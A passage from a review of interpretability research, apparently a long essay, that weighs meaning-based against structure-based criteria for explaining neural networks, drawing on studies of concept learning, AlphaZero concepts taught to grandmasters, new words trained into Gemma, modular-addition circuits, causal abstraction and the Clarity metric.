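An experiment with 56 students at New York University varied both the number of features and their meaning. The students learned to tell two kinds of vehicle apart from descriptions with either five or ten features. For half of the students, the features fitted a cold or a hot climate, such as "has snow plow" or "made in Africa". For the others, the features were ordinary and unrelated, such as the number of doors. All the features were equally informative, and every group needed at least three to classify the vehicles correctly. The students then saw single features and said which kind of vehicle each belonged to.

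| Features in each description | Average number learned, unrelated features | Average number learned, features with a theme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.25 | 4.07 |
| 10 | 4.36 | 9.29 |

The researchers corrected these figures for guessing. When the number of features doubled from five to ten, students learned about one more feature if the features were unrelated, and more than five more if they had a theme. Students who saw five features could not score above five, but this limit does not explain the difference, because only seven of the 14 students who saw five features with a theme learned them all, while all 14 who saw ten learned at least five.

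This is good evidence that familiar concepts let a person learn more parts, provided the concepts are connected. The idea of chunks predicts this result, since a student can remember "built for the cold" and work out many of the features from it. The result also fits the finding by Allahyari and Lavesson that students preferred larger models when they knew the subject. But assigning one feature at a time to a category is much easier than following how ten features interact, so the experiment does not show whether a theme helps people work through more steps as well as remember more parts.

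The students could have guessed some of their answers from the theme. To check, the researchers taught another 20 students five themed features and tested them on all ten. On average, these students consistently classified 4.7 of the five features they had learned and 3.8 of the five they had not, although they took about 0.3 seconds longer on the untaught features at first. In the main experiment, students with ten themed features had answered faster than those with five, so they had probably learned most of the features rather than guessed them.

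Filling in missing features is useful when the theme is a reliable guide, but a theme can also keep people from noticing what the examples contain. Murphy and Allopenna found that people who learned connected features did not distinguish between common and rare ones when judging how typical each was. If the bank's long tree uses familiar terms, a loan officer who has read half of it could probably guess much of the rest. But where the classifier departs from normal lending practice, the officer would guess wrong and might remember the guess as part of the tree.

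## Concepts in networks that have no human name

A network learns whatever categories reduce its errors, and these may include some that people have had no reason to name. Suppose the bank's classifier relies on debts, missed payments, length of employment and a fourth feature, which is active for a group of applicants that no loan officer has a word for. An interpretation with all four parts matches the classifier on 99 applicants in 100, but scores 0.75 on a meaning-based criterion that measures the share of recognisable parts. If the analyst deletes the fourth part, the score rises to 1 and the match falls to 90 applicants in 100.

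The main objection to the meaning-based criterion generalises this case. If networks use categories that no human has, a criterion that favours familiar concepts also favours interpretations that leave those categories out, and can rank an unfaithful interpretation above a faithful one.

The objection matters mainly because researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly and readers cannot see what an explanation omits. If researchers compared only equally faithful interpretations, they would rule out the three-part version before considering its vocabulary. How much the objection matters also depends on how common such categories are and whether people could learn them.

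### Unfamiliar concepts and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people lack but could learn from concepts that people could never learn. If C_M is the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H is the set people understand, then C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people do not understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts.

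Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no alien concepts" conjecture is that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for people to understand. They restate it as the principle of explanatory optimism, which in its strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and in its weak form most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

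Limited working memory doesn't refute the principle, which allows people to use notes, tools, good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to a fact about computation: a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, can simulate any other Turing machine. Perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind in their class. But the comparison supports the principle less than it seems to, because a person with enough paper could simulate a network by doing all its arithmetic and still have no idea what its features meant, like a clerk who applies the bank's rule in symbols.

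Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for the principle's truth. They argue that interpretability research depends on the weak form, since researchers could hardly explain models if they couldn't understand most of the important concepts in them. This is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. The principle is also hard to refute until someone defines the complexity class, because a defender could say that any incomprehensible model falls outside the class.

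There is evidence that at least one superhuman network represents some human concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations.

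### Whether existing words are enough

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect differences even where the two seem to share a concept. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Using the ordinary word makes researchers more likely to assume they have found what they were looking for.

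They consider the objection that machines' concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. They reply that people still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and that machines will probably move further from human concepts as they surpass human ability. But a machine can surpass people without new concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack.

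Another objection is that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words such as "houseboat".

This concession turns much of the vocabulary argument into an argument about length. Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe a concept and an explanation uses the concept 50 times. Repeating the description takes 10,000 bits. Defining a new word once and using 10 bits for each use takes 700. The new word helps here because the reader can treat the concept as a single chunk, which is a benefit of structure as much as of meaning.

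Existing vocabulary would be a more serious barrier if it could not describe some concepts at all. Hewitt and colleagues' most striking candidate is the concept behind AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it. This is some evidence of an unfamiliar concept, but it does not show that nobody could describe it.

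### Mixed meanings and the vocabulary behind them

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. By this definition, if a neuron is active on pictures of tigers and pictures of cars, the set of pictures that activate it is itself a concept, and the neuron seems to mix two concepts only because people have separate words for tigers and cars. The paper also cites an argument by Cammarata that neurons which seem to mix several concepts often detect one coherent pattern.

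The researcher can then measure the mismatch between a neuron and a word by counting the inputs that fit the word but don't activate the neuron and the inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the word. If all 30 tigers and all 20 cars in a collection of pictures activate the neuron, and nothing else does, the mismatch is 20 for "tiger", 30 for "car", and zero for a new word that means "tiger or car".

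But a new word can remove the mismatch for any neuron. Even 50 pictures have 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about a million billion. If every subset counts as a concept, every neuron has a single clear meaning, and a meaning-based criterion cannot distinguish good interpretations from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' definition shows that mixed meaning is relative to a vocabulary, but it provides no way to decide which sets should have a word.

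Mathematics also gives a reason to expect that the sets a network can easily represent will differ from those people name. In the standard kind of sparse autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose loan applicants' incomes lie along a line. A single feature could pick out high incomes, and two features active together could pick out middling ones, if one were active above 30,000 and the other below 60,000. But no group of features active together could pick out only the very low and very high incomes, which a loan officer would call "unusual", because any group that covers both ends also covers the middle.

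Zhang and colleagues prove in general that such a group can exactly separate a concept from all other inputs only if the smallest convex region around the concept contains no other inputs. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem concerns what features could represent with suitable weights, which training may not find.

A group of features can also have a familiar meaning when the individual features do not. For example, if one neuron is active on tigers and cars, and another on tigers and boats, only tigers activate both. Methods that score each feature's label separately would miss this shared meaning.

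### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn a network's concepts without having words for them. They represented each concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activation space. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so in each position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction with few nonzero entries that satisfied

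vᵀz_t⁺ ≥ vᵀz_t⁻ for every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the network's activations t moves into the line AlphaZero chose, and z_t⁻ is its activations t moves into a worse line. The concept is therefore at least as strongly present at each move of the chosen line as at the same move of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find sophisticated concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move.

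They then selected concepts that were teachable and new. To test teachability, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test novelty, they reconstructed each remaining concept from the network's activations on human games and from its activations on AlphaZero's own games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates and left about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

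Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
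|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than chance, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

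In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. Another puzzle for the same concept involved sacrificing a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the positions have in common.

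This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from a network without having a word for it, but it is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Studying AlphaZero's moves may just have encouraged them to look for surprising ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with grandmasters, who look for such moves all the time. A comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers made that comparison only with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from unrelated ones.

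The study also gives little support to explanatory optimism as a general principle. Schut and colleagues first discarded every concept they could not teach to another network, then taught 13 of the remaining ones to four of the best players in the world.

### New words for a model's categories

Chess players can learn a concept from example positions, but a loan officer or an auditor usually needs words. Hewitt and colleagues tried adding a new word to Google's language model Gemma. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, using prompts that contained it, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. They kept the rest of the model fixed, so its behavior was unchanged whenever the word was absent.

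Two of the researchers' new words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One made it much more likely to write responses of a requested length, and the other was a request for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly, Gemma chose 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing gives a 69 per cent chance within ten. Adding the second word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

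A third word, good_M, was meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good_M" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good_M". A request for a good_M tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, while a request for one that was not good_M produced a refusal.

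The training had not included "not good_M", so "good_M" evidently worked with ordinary language. It captured at least part of Gemma's standard for a good answer. But Hewitt and colleagues report no test of whether someone who had used the word could predict Gemma's scores, so this experiment shows more about controlling a model than about understanding it.

Asking the model to define a new word can also mislead people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its answers was "lack", which few readers would guess meant "in one sentence". The paper calls words that have this effect on the model but seem wrong to people "machine-only synonyms". A familiar label can therefore fail the strongest version of the meaning-based criterion even if the model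 supplies it.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Some unfamiliar concepts are easy to explain. Consider a small network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, which is a prime. Clocks do the same with 12: five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. The network can solve the problem by giving each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a fixed whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

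cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

These give the network the angle of the sum. It then scores every possible answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

The score is 1 if c is the correct remainder. Any other c scores lower because 113 is prime, so any k from 1 to 112 gives all 113 numbers different angles.

The calculation is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. If k = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before. To add 5 and 4, the network combines angles of 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The total is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the angle for 2, and 2 is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.62, and the other four score below zero.

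With 113 numbers, neighbouring angles are so close that the best wrong answers score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If the network adds the scores for two frequencies, k = 1 and k = 11, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one 1.84, a gap about 100 times larger. The method needs four stored values for each number, or 452 in all, and 460 multiplications for each sum. A table of all the answers would have 12,769 entries.

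Researchers often study small networks that do modular arithmetic. Barez and colleagues include a 2023 study of such networks by Nanda and colleagues in their history of the field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as evidence that at least some networks learn genuine algorithms.

A reader who tried to label one of these features from its strongest examples would probably fail. The cosine with k = 11 is largest for 0, then for 41 and 72, then for 31 and 82, then for 10 and 103. No everyday category contains just these numbers, but a mathematician could notice that multiplying any of them by 11 gives a number close to a multiple of 113. For example, 11 × 41 is 451, and 4 × 113 is 452.

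A much more familiar explanation is that the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. This procedure gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs and is easy to understand, but it does not describe what the network does. Someone who judged explanations by how familiar their concepts are would prefer this one, and could not discover the mistake by comparing correct outputs.

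The two explanations predict different errors. Suppose someone removes the part of the network with k = 1 and adds a little random noise to the rest. If the right answer is 50, the most likely wrong answers are 9 and 91, because their angles at k = 11 are closest to the angle for 50. The familiar explanation gives no reason to expect those two numbers.

### Structure without names

One reply to the objection is to judge an interpretation by its structure alone, whether or not its parts have names. An analyst would then have no reason to leave out a part just because it was unfamiliar. In the addition network, a reader who had never heard of a cosine could look up the stored values in a table, follow the formulas and predict every answer, including the errors at 9 and 91.

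But the reader might not know what the numbers in the calculation mean. With 7 in place of 113, the same network can work out days of the week. If Sunday is 0, then Friday is 5 and Tuesday is 2, so the calculation above also shows that four days after Friday is Tuesday. Nothing in the weights shows whether the numbers stand for remainders or days.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain how philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries the information, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a day of the week. According to one family of theories, a vehicle gets its content from a match between structure inside the system and the structure of something outside it. But days of the week and remainders after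 division by 7 have the same structure, so a structural interpretation alone would not show which of them a network represents. Someone would also have to find out what the inputs stand for.

A purely structural interpretation may be enough for someone who only needs to predict the model's output, but a loan officer deciding whether it was fair to refuse someone because "A9 equals t" also needs to know what "A9" and "t" mean.

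### From familiar concepts to learnable ones

A better reply is to keep the requirement that concepts be meaningful, but to count a concept as meaningful if readers can learn it when taught. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing people's understanding of a machine's concept by asking them to identify it in new examples and comparing their answers with the machine's. The concept could be as unfamiliar as "neuron 1383 fires". The model itself could teach the concept through examples and quizzes.

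Testing people on new examples also helps decide which sets deserve a word. Someone could memorise an arbitrary selection of 25 pictures but could not say whether a new picture belonged with them. "Tigers and cars" would pass, because most people can already recognise both. The feature with k = 11 would pass too, once someone explained that the numbers lie on a circle with 113 places and that adding 1 moves 11 places round it. A person who can read a clock could probably learn this in a few minutes. The faithful explanation of the addition network would then no longer be ranked below the familiar one just because its features were strange at first.

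Whether people can learn a concept depends heavily on who they are and how much time they have. Four world champions improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, but an average club player might not have. In the experiments on aliens' meals, each newly defined term added several seconds to every answer when people had little time to practise. A claim that a concept is learnable therefore means little without a description of the learners, the teaching and the time taken.

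People may pass the test without being able to say what they have learned. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves, but even the researchers struggled to describe the concepts behind them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) sets a more demanding standard for strategies that machines discover. People must be able to recognise that a strategy is better, learn it from others and pass it on. The paper cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions, unlike those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

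If the criterion requires concepts to be learnable rather than familiar, it no longer rewards an analyst for leaving out unfamiliar concepts, but it still rewards leaving out any that people cannot learn, so the original objection still applies to those. If the weak principle of explanatory optimism is true, unlearnable concepts account for only a small part of what matters. In the meantime, the bank's analyst could keep the fourth feature in the interpretation under an arbitrary symbol and report that nobody has explained it, although it changes the outcome for nine applicants in 100.

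Analysts can do this only if they know the feature exists. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect a missing concept from its effects on known ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes underground can get closer to both, if distance is measured along a path at the traveller's own depth. On a globe of radius 1, someone at the equator is 1.57 from each pole on the surface and 1.26 from each at a depth of 0.2.

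The traveller's two known concepts are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth. If two things both fall as a third rises, one would expect them to rise and fall together. Parisini and colleagues say that a hidden concept "frustrates" two known concepts when the signs conflict in this way. To find such conflicts, they compare the known concepts in a concept bottleneck model with the features of a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to directions that affect the model's predictions. In 50 simulations of each world, this measure was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005). An unweighted comparison of directions did not distinguish the two worlds (p = 0.12).

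The method can reveal a missing concept only if that concept disturbs the relations between known ones. In the simulated flat world, the model had to predict whether treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. Depth also mattered for that prediction, but it was unrelated to the distances from the poles, so it caused no conflict that would have revealed that it was missing.

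## Proposals that combine meaning and structure

Labels for a model's parts are easy to produce, whether they use old or new concepts. If nothing limits the structure that connects the labelled parts to the model's output, a reader can learn almost nothing from an interpretation even when every name in it is familiar. A mathematical proof and experiments with random words support this.

### Random words as concepts

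The final classifier of a concept bottleneck model can use concept leakage, the extra information that concept predictions carry beyond what the concepts' names suggest. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers replaced the concepts with random words. With enough words and a dense final classifier, which can give every concept a weight for every answer, the model was about as accurate as one with concepts chosen by people or language models.

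A case with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose an image network sums up each picture in the activations a₁ and a₂, and the right answer depends on 3a₁ − a₂. The bottleneck turns them into two concept scores, "teapot" = a₁ + a₂ and "Tuesday" = a₁ − a₂. A classifier that adds the teapot score to twice the Tuesday score gets

(a₁ + a₂) + 2(a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ − a₂

which is exactly what it needs, although the pictures have nothing to do with teapots or Tuesdays. In general, n independent mixtures of n activations contain everything the activations do. The experiments found that about half as many concepts as activations could be enough to preserve accuracy.

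If a limit on structure allowed the classifier to use only one of the two scores, it could not recover 3a₁ − a₂, and what that score measured would matter much more.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher uses an alignment map to pair each variable in the algorithm with something in the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

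The network that adds numbers by combining angles on a circle illustrates the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to show that it adds the two numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts 113 when the total is too large. A powerful enough map could recover both numbers from the stored cosines and sines, add them, and treat the total as a variable inside the network. When the researcher changed the total, the map could produce activations that led to the matching answer. The algorithm would pass the test because the map had calculated the total itself.

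Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, which add up activations with fixed weights. They justify this choice with the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and networks represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, along curves. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

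### Four symmetries

One response is to list every constraint an interpretable model must satisfy. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a model is interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer that the user would work out from the translated inputs. They note that this makes any function interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. This problem is close to the one with unrestricted maps, so they also require the translation to preserve meaning.

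*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) expands the idea into four requirements, which it calls symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when something else changes.

| Symmetry | Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can work out the model's answers | The goal that the others serve |
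| Information invariance | The model keeps what matters for the task and discards the rest | Structure |
| Concept-closure invariance | Each term covers the same objects for the model and the user | Meaning |
| Structural invariance | The model combines concepts in a way the user can reason about | Structure, relative to the user |

Information invariance makes the first requirement possible to check. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is nearer 10⁸⁰.) If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant, only 1,024 cases need checking. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity and modularity as means to this end, not as requirements in their own right.

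Concept-closure invariance rules out bad translations. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words cover the same objects, but translating it as "un" ("one") is not.

Structural invariance depends on how the user reasons. The paper's example is a model that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose the bank flags an application when only one of two official records shows that the applicant has a job. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the first and second records show a job, and 0 otherwise. The model turns the following score into a probability, with a higher score making a flag more likely:

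4(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) − 2

A student can reason only by adding points for each record. A researcher can also add a term that applies when both records show a job. Each tries to reproduce the model's scores:

| Records that show a job | Model | Student | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | −2 | 6 | −2 |

To match the first three rows, the student has to start from −2 and add 4 points for each record that shows a job, which wrongly gives 6 when both do. No other choice of points would match all four rows either. The researcher subtracts 8 when both records show a job and gets the right score, −2. Both of them know what it means for a record to show a job, so the model is equally meaningful to them, but it is interpretable only to the researcher.

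Barbiero and colleagues assume that the forms of reasoning available to a user are already known. Their definition is precise given that information, but obtaining it requires experiments, and people's abilities change with teaching. A real student could probably learn "flag the application if the records disagree" in a few seconds.

The symmetries do help identify what a method lacks. A decision tree that splits on single pixels fails concept closure, even if it has few splits. A model that predicts familiar concepts and then feeds them into an unrestricted neural network fails structural invariance. The paper says that researchers who work with named concepts have neglected structural invariance, while those who study the insides of networks have paid too little attention to concept closure and information invariance. However, its claim that concept bottleneck models satisfy concept closure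 by construction is too strong, because leakage shows that part of a model can be named after a human concept without keeping that concept's meaning.

### Building requirements in or penalising violations

A later version of the theory, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, has three symmetries. The model's concepts must agree with the user's, the output must not change unless a concept changes, and the model must combine concepts in a form the user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues do not require every model to be sparse, because the form a user can handle depends on the user and the subject.

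They measure violations of the second symmetry on a scale from 0 to 1, by checking whether changes in the concepts can explain small changes in the output. They first tested the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote alongside its answers. The violation was consistently above 0.8, so the predictions depended little on the information in the written reasoning. They then tested Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 concepts learned from labels. The 500 or so most active concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1, but 500 concepts are far too many for a person to follow. When they kept only the 16 most active, the output depended on just those 16, but the predictions got worse.

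A designer can enforce a symmetry by penalising violations during training or by building the symmetry into the network. In controlled tests, penalised models satisfied the symmetries only approximately, and only on data like their training data. Models with the symmetries built in satisfied them on every input.

Building interpretability into a model can make its predictions worse. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that could use only its concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a residual, a second path for information not captured by the concepts, removed most of the difference. In the best design, the residual could not affect how the concept-based part learned.

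They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the full model's predictions also depended on the residual. With the residual switched off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model. The design therefore keeps part of an accurate model interpretable, but that part does not fully explain the output.

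### Description length with a cost for matching concepts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put a price on both criteria instead of imposing them as separate requirements. They extend description length with a second term:

L = L_rep + L_int

L_rep measures the complexity of the model's components and the connections between them. L_int measures the difficulty of matching those components to concepts the reader has. It is higher when a component is further from the reader's way of thinking.

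Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies animals and their colours. At first, the same parts of the model do both tasks. Someone then rewrites the model, without changing what it computes, so that one part handles animals and another handles colours. The new parts are simpler, and each is easy to explain. Gauderis and colleagues call a rewriting that lowers L_rep a compressive refinement.

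Faithfulness is a separate requirement rather than a term in the sum. Each explanation must contain enough detail to rebuild the component it describes, within a tolerance that the user chooses. The description "a mathematical function" is true and very short, but nobody could rebuild a component from it. Because the weights are known exactly, Gauderis and colleagues prefer to fix the required faithfulness first and then look for the least complex explanation.

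Under their parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement improves an explanation when structural cost falls by at least as much as matching cost rises. For example, if rewriting the bank's classifier lowers the structural cost from 1,000 bits to 700, and the matching cost was originally 200 bits, the rewriting is an improvement as long as the new matching cost is at most 500 bits.

| Version | Structural cost | Matching cost | Total |
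|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Rewritten, with fairly unfamiliar parts | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Rewritten, with very unfamiliar parts | 700 | 550 | 1,250 |

The rewriting lowers the total in the second row but not in the third. At a matching cost of 500, it leaves the total unchanged. The figures might change like this if the original parts stood for debts and missed payments, and each new part mixed several facts that someone would have to explain to a loan officer.

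The second term, for matching, also addresses the dilemma about alignment maps. A complicated map takes many bits to describe, so this term would be larger for the researcher who did the arithmetic in the map. But the number of bits depends on the code for describing maps, and research has made much less progress on the matching term than on the structural one. The bank could count the bits in its tree today, but it has no comparable way to tell whether the matching term is 450 or 550 bits.

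### Whether compression tracks human understanding

In practice, researchers compress the structure and hope that the result is easier to understand. According to Gauderis and colleagues, this is safe if the code is "comonotonic" with the matching cost, meaning that a version of a model with a shorter description is always at least as easy to match to the reader's concepts as one with a longer description. Every compressive refinement then meets the parsimony criterion, because it lowers the structural cost without raising the matching cost.

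The theorem is correct, but it assumes nearly everything in dispute. It leaves open whether a usable code has this property, and the evidence is mixed. In favour, a sparse transformer trained on children's stories had more weights with a short working description than its dense counterpart. The shortest descriptions of handwritten digits also used recognisable pen strokes.

Other results show that simple codes don't have the property. Rotating one layer of an image network left far fewer concepts with a matching unit. But the rotated network computes the same function with no more weights than the original, so a code that uses the same number of bits for every weight gives both networks the same length. The condition would then require both networks to be equally easy to match to concepts, but the rotated one was harder to match. Feature absorption is a more direct counterexample, because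 it shortens the description under a simple code but makes a feature fit its label less well.

Defining a term is a standard way to shorten a repetitive text, but people in the alien experiments were slower when the rules defined new terms. The names were unfamiliar, and the difficulty of matching them to concepts outweighed the benefit of a simpler structure.

Gauderis and colleagues recommend a code that gives shorter descriptions to models with properties they expect to help people, such as sparsity or hierarchy. They connect this to explanatory optimism, though their formal results do not assume it. They say that if this optimism is wrong for some model, failing to find a compressive refinement will indicate it. But the search may also fail because it was poor or because the code favoured the wrong properties. They also acknowledge that standard description length assumes a reader with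 unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of human readers.

Compression is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate parts, but someone still has to check whether readers understand them.

### Clarity, an average of three scores

Applied researchers have proposed simpler measures. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, score concept bottleneck models on three quantities. Sparsity is the share of all listed concepts that are inactive on a given picture. Precision is the share of active concepts that people marked as present in the picture. Accuracy is how often the model classifies pictures correctly. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

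Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

The harmonic mean gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. The table compares two invented models.

| Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Ordinary average | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The second model activates very few concepts, but four in five of them are wrong, so its precision is 0.2. This lowers an ordinary average of the three scores only moderately. It lowers Clarity much more, to at most 0.43 even if the other two scores are perfect.

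Panousis and Marcos tested models on photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes. Their most accurate model classified 83.2 per cent of the pictures correctly but had a Clarity of only 0.33. It used about 51 attributes per picture, of which 15 per cent were right. The model with the highest Clarity, 0.72, was 77.5 per cent accurate and used about 11 attributes per picture, of which 54 per cent were right. Selecting by accuracy alone would therefore favour the model whose explanations were mostly false. Panousis and Marcos treat low precision as a measurable sign of behaviour like leakage.

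The sparsity score depends on the total number of concepts, which can make it misleading. A model that uses 10 of 312 concepts scores 0.97, but so does one that uses 320 of 10,000, too many for anyone to follow. Adding concepts that are never active raises the score without making any explanation shorter.

In a study of how far people trust such models, 50 participants each saw 30 pictures with the concepts a model had used. They judged how likely the model was to have classified each picture correctly, and Panousis and Marcos averaged these judgments to give each model a trust score. The trust score had a correlation of 0.975 with Clarity, compared with 0.967 for the geometric mean of the three scores, 0.940 for precision alone and 0.912 for the ordinary average. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.468, which was not statistically significant.

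These figures do not show that the harmonic mean is the best choice, because the published p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only eight models, far too few to distinguish 0.975 from 0.967. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation of 0.975, so the study supports the meaning-based part of Clarity but not the structural part. The study also measured people's general trust in the models, which may differ from their ability to tell right classifications from wrong ones.

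### The number of contributing concepts

De Santis and colleagues avoid the problem with sparsity by counting the concepts that matter to a decision. To compute their number of contributing concepts (NCC), they multiply each concept's score by its weight for a particular answer and ignore the sign. They then count how many concepts, starting with the largest contributor, it takes to reach a set share of the total, and average that count over pictures and possible answers.

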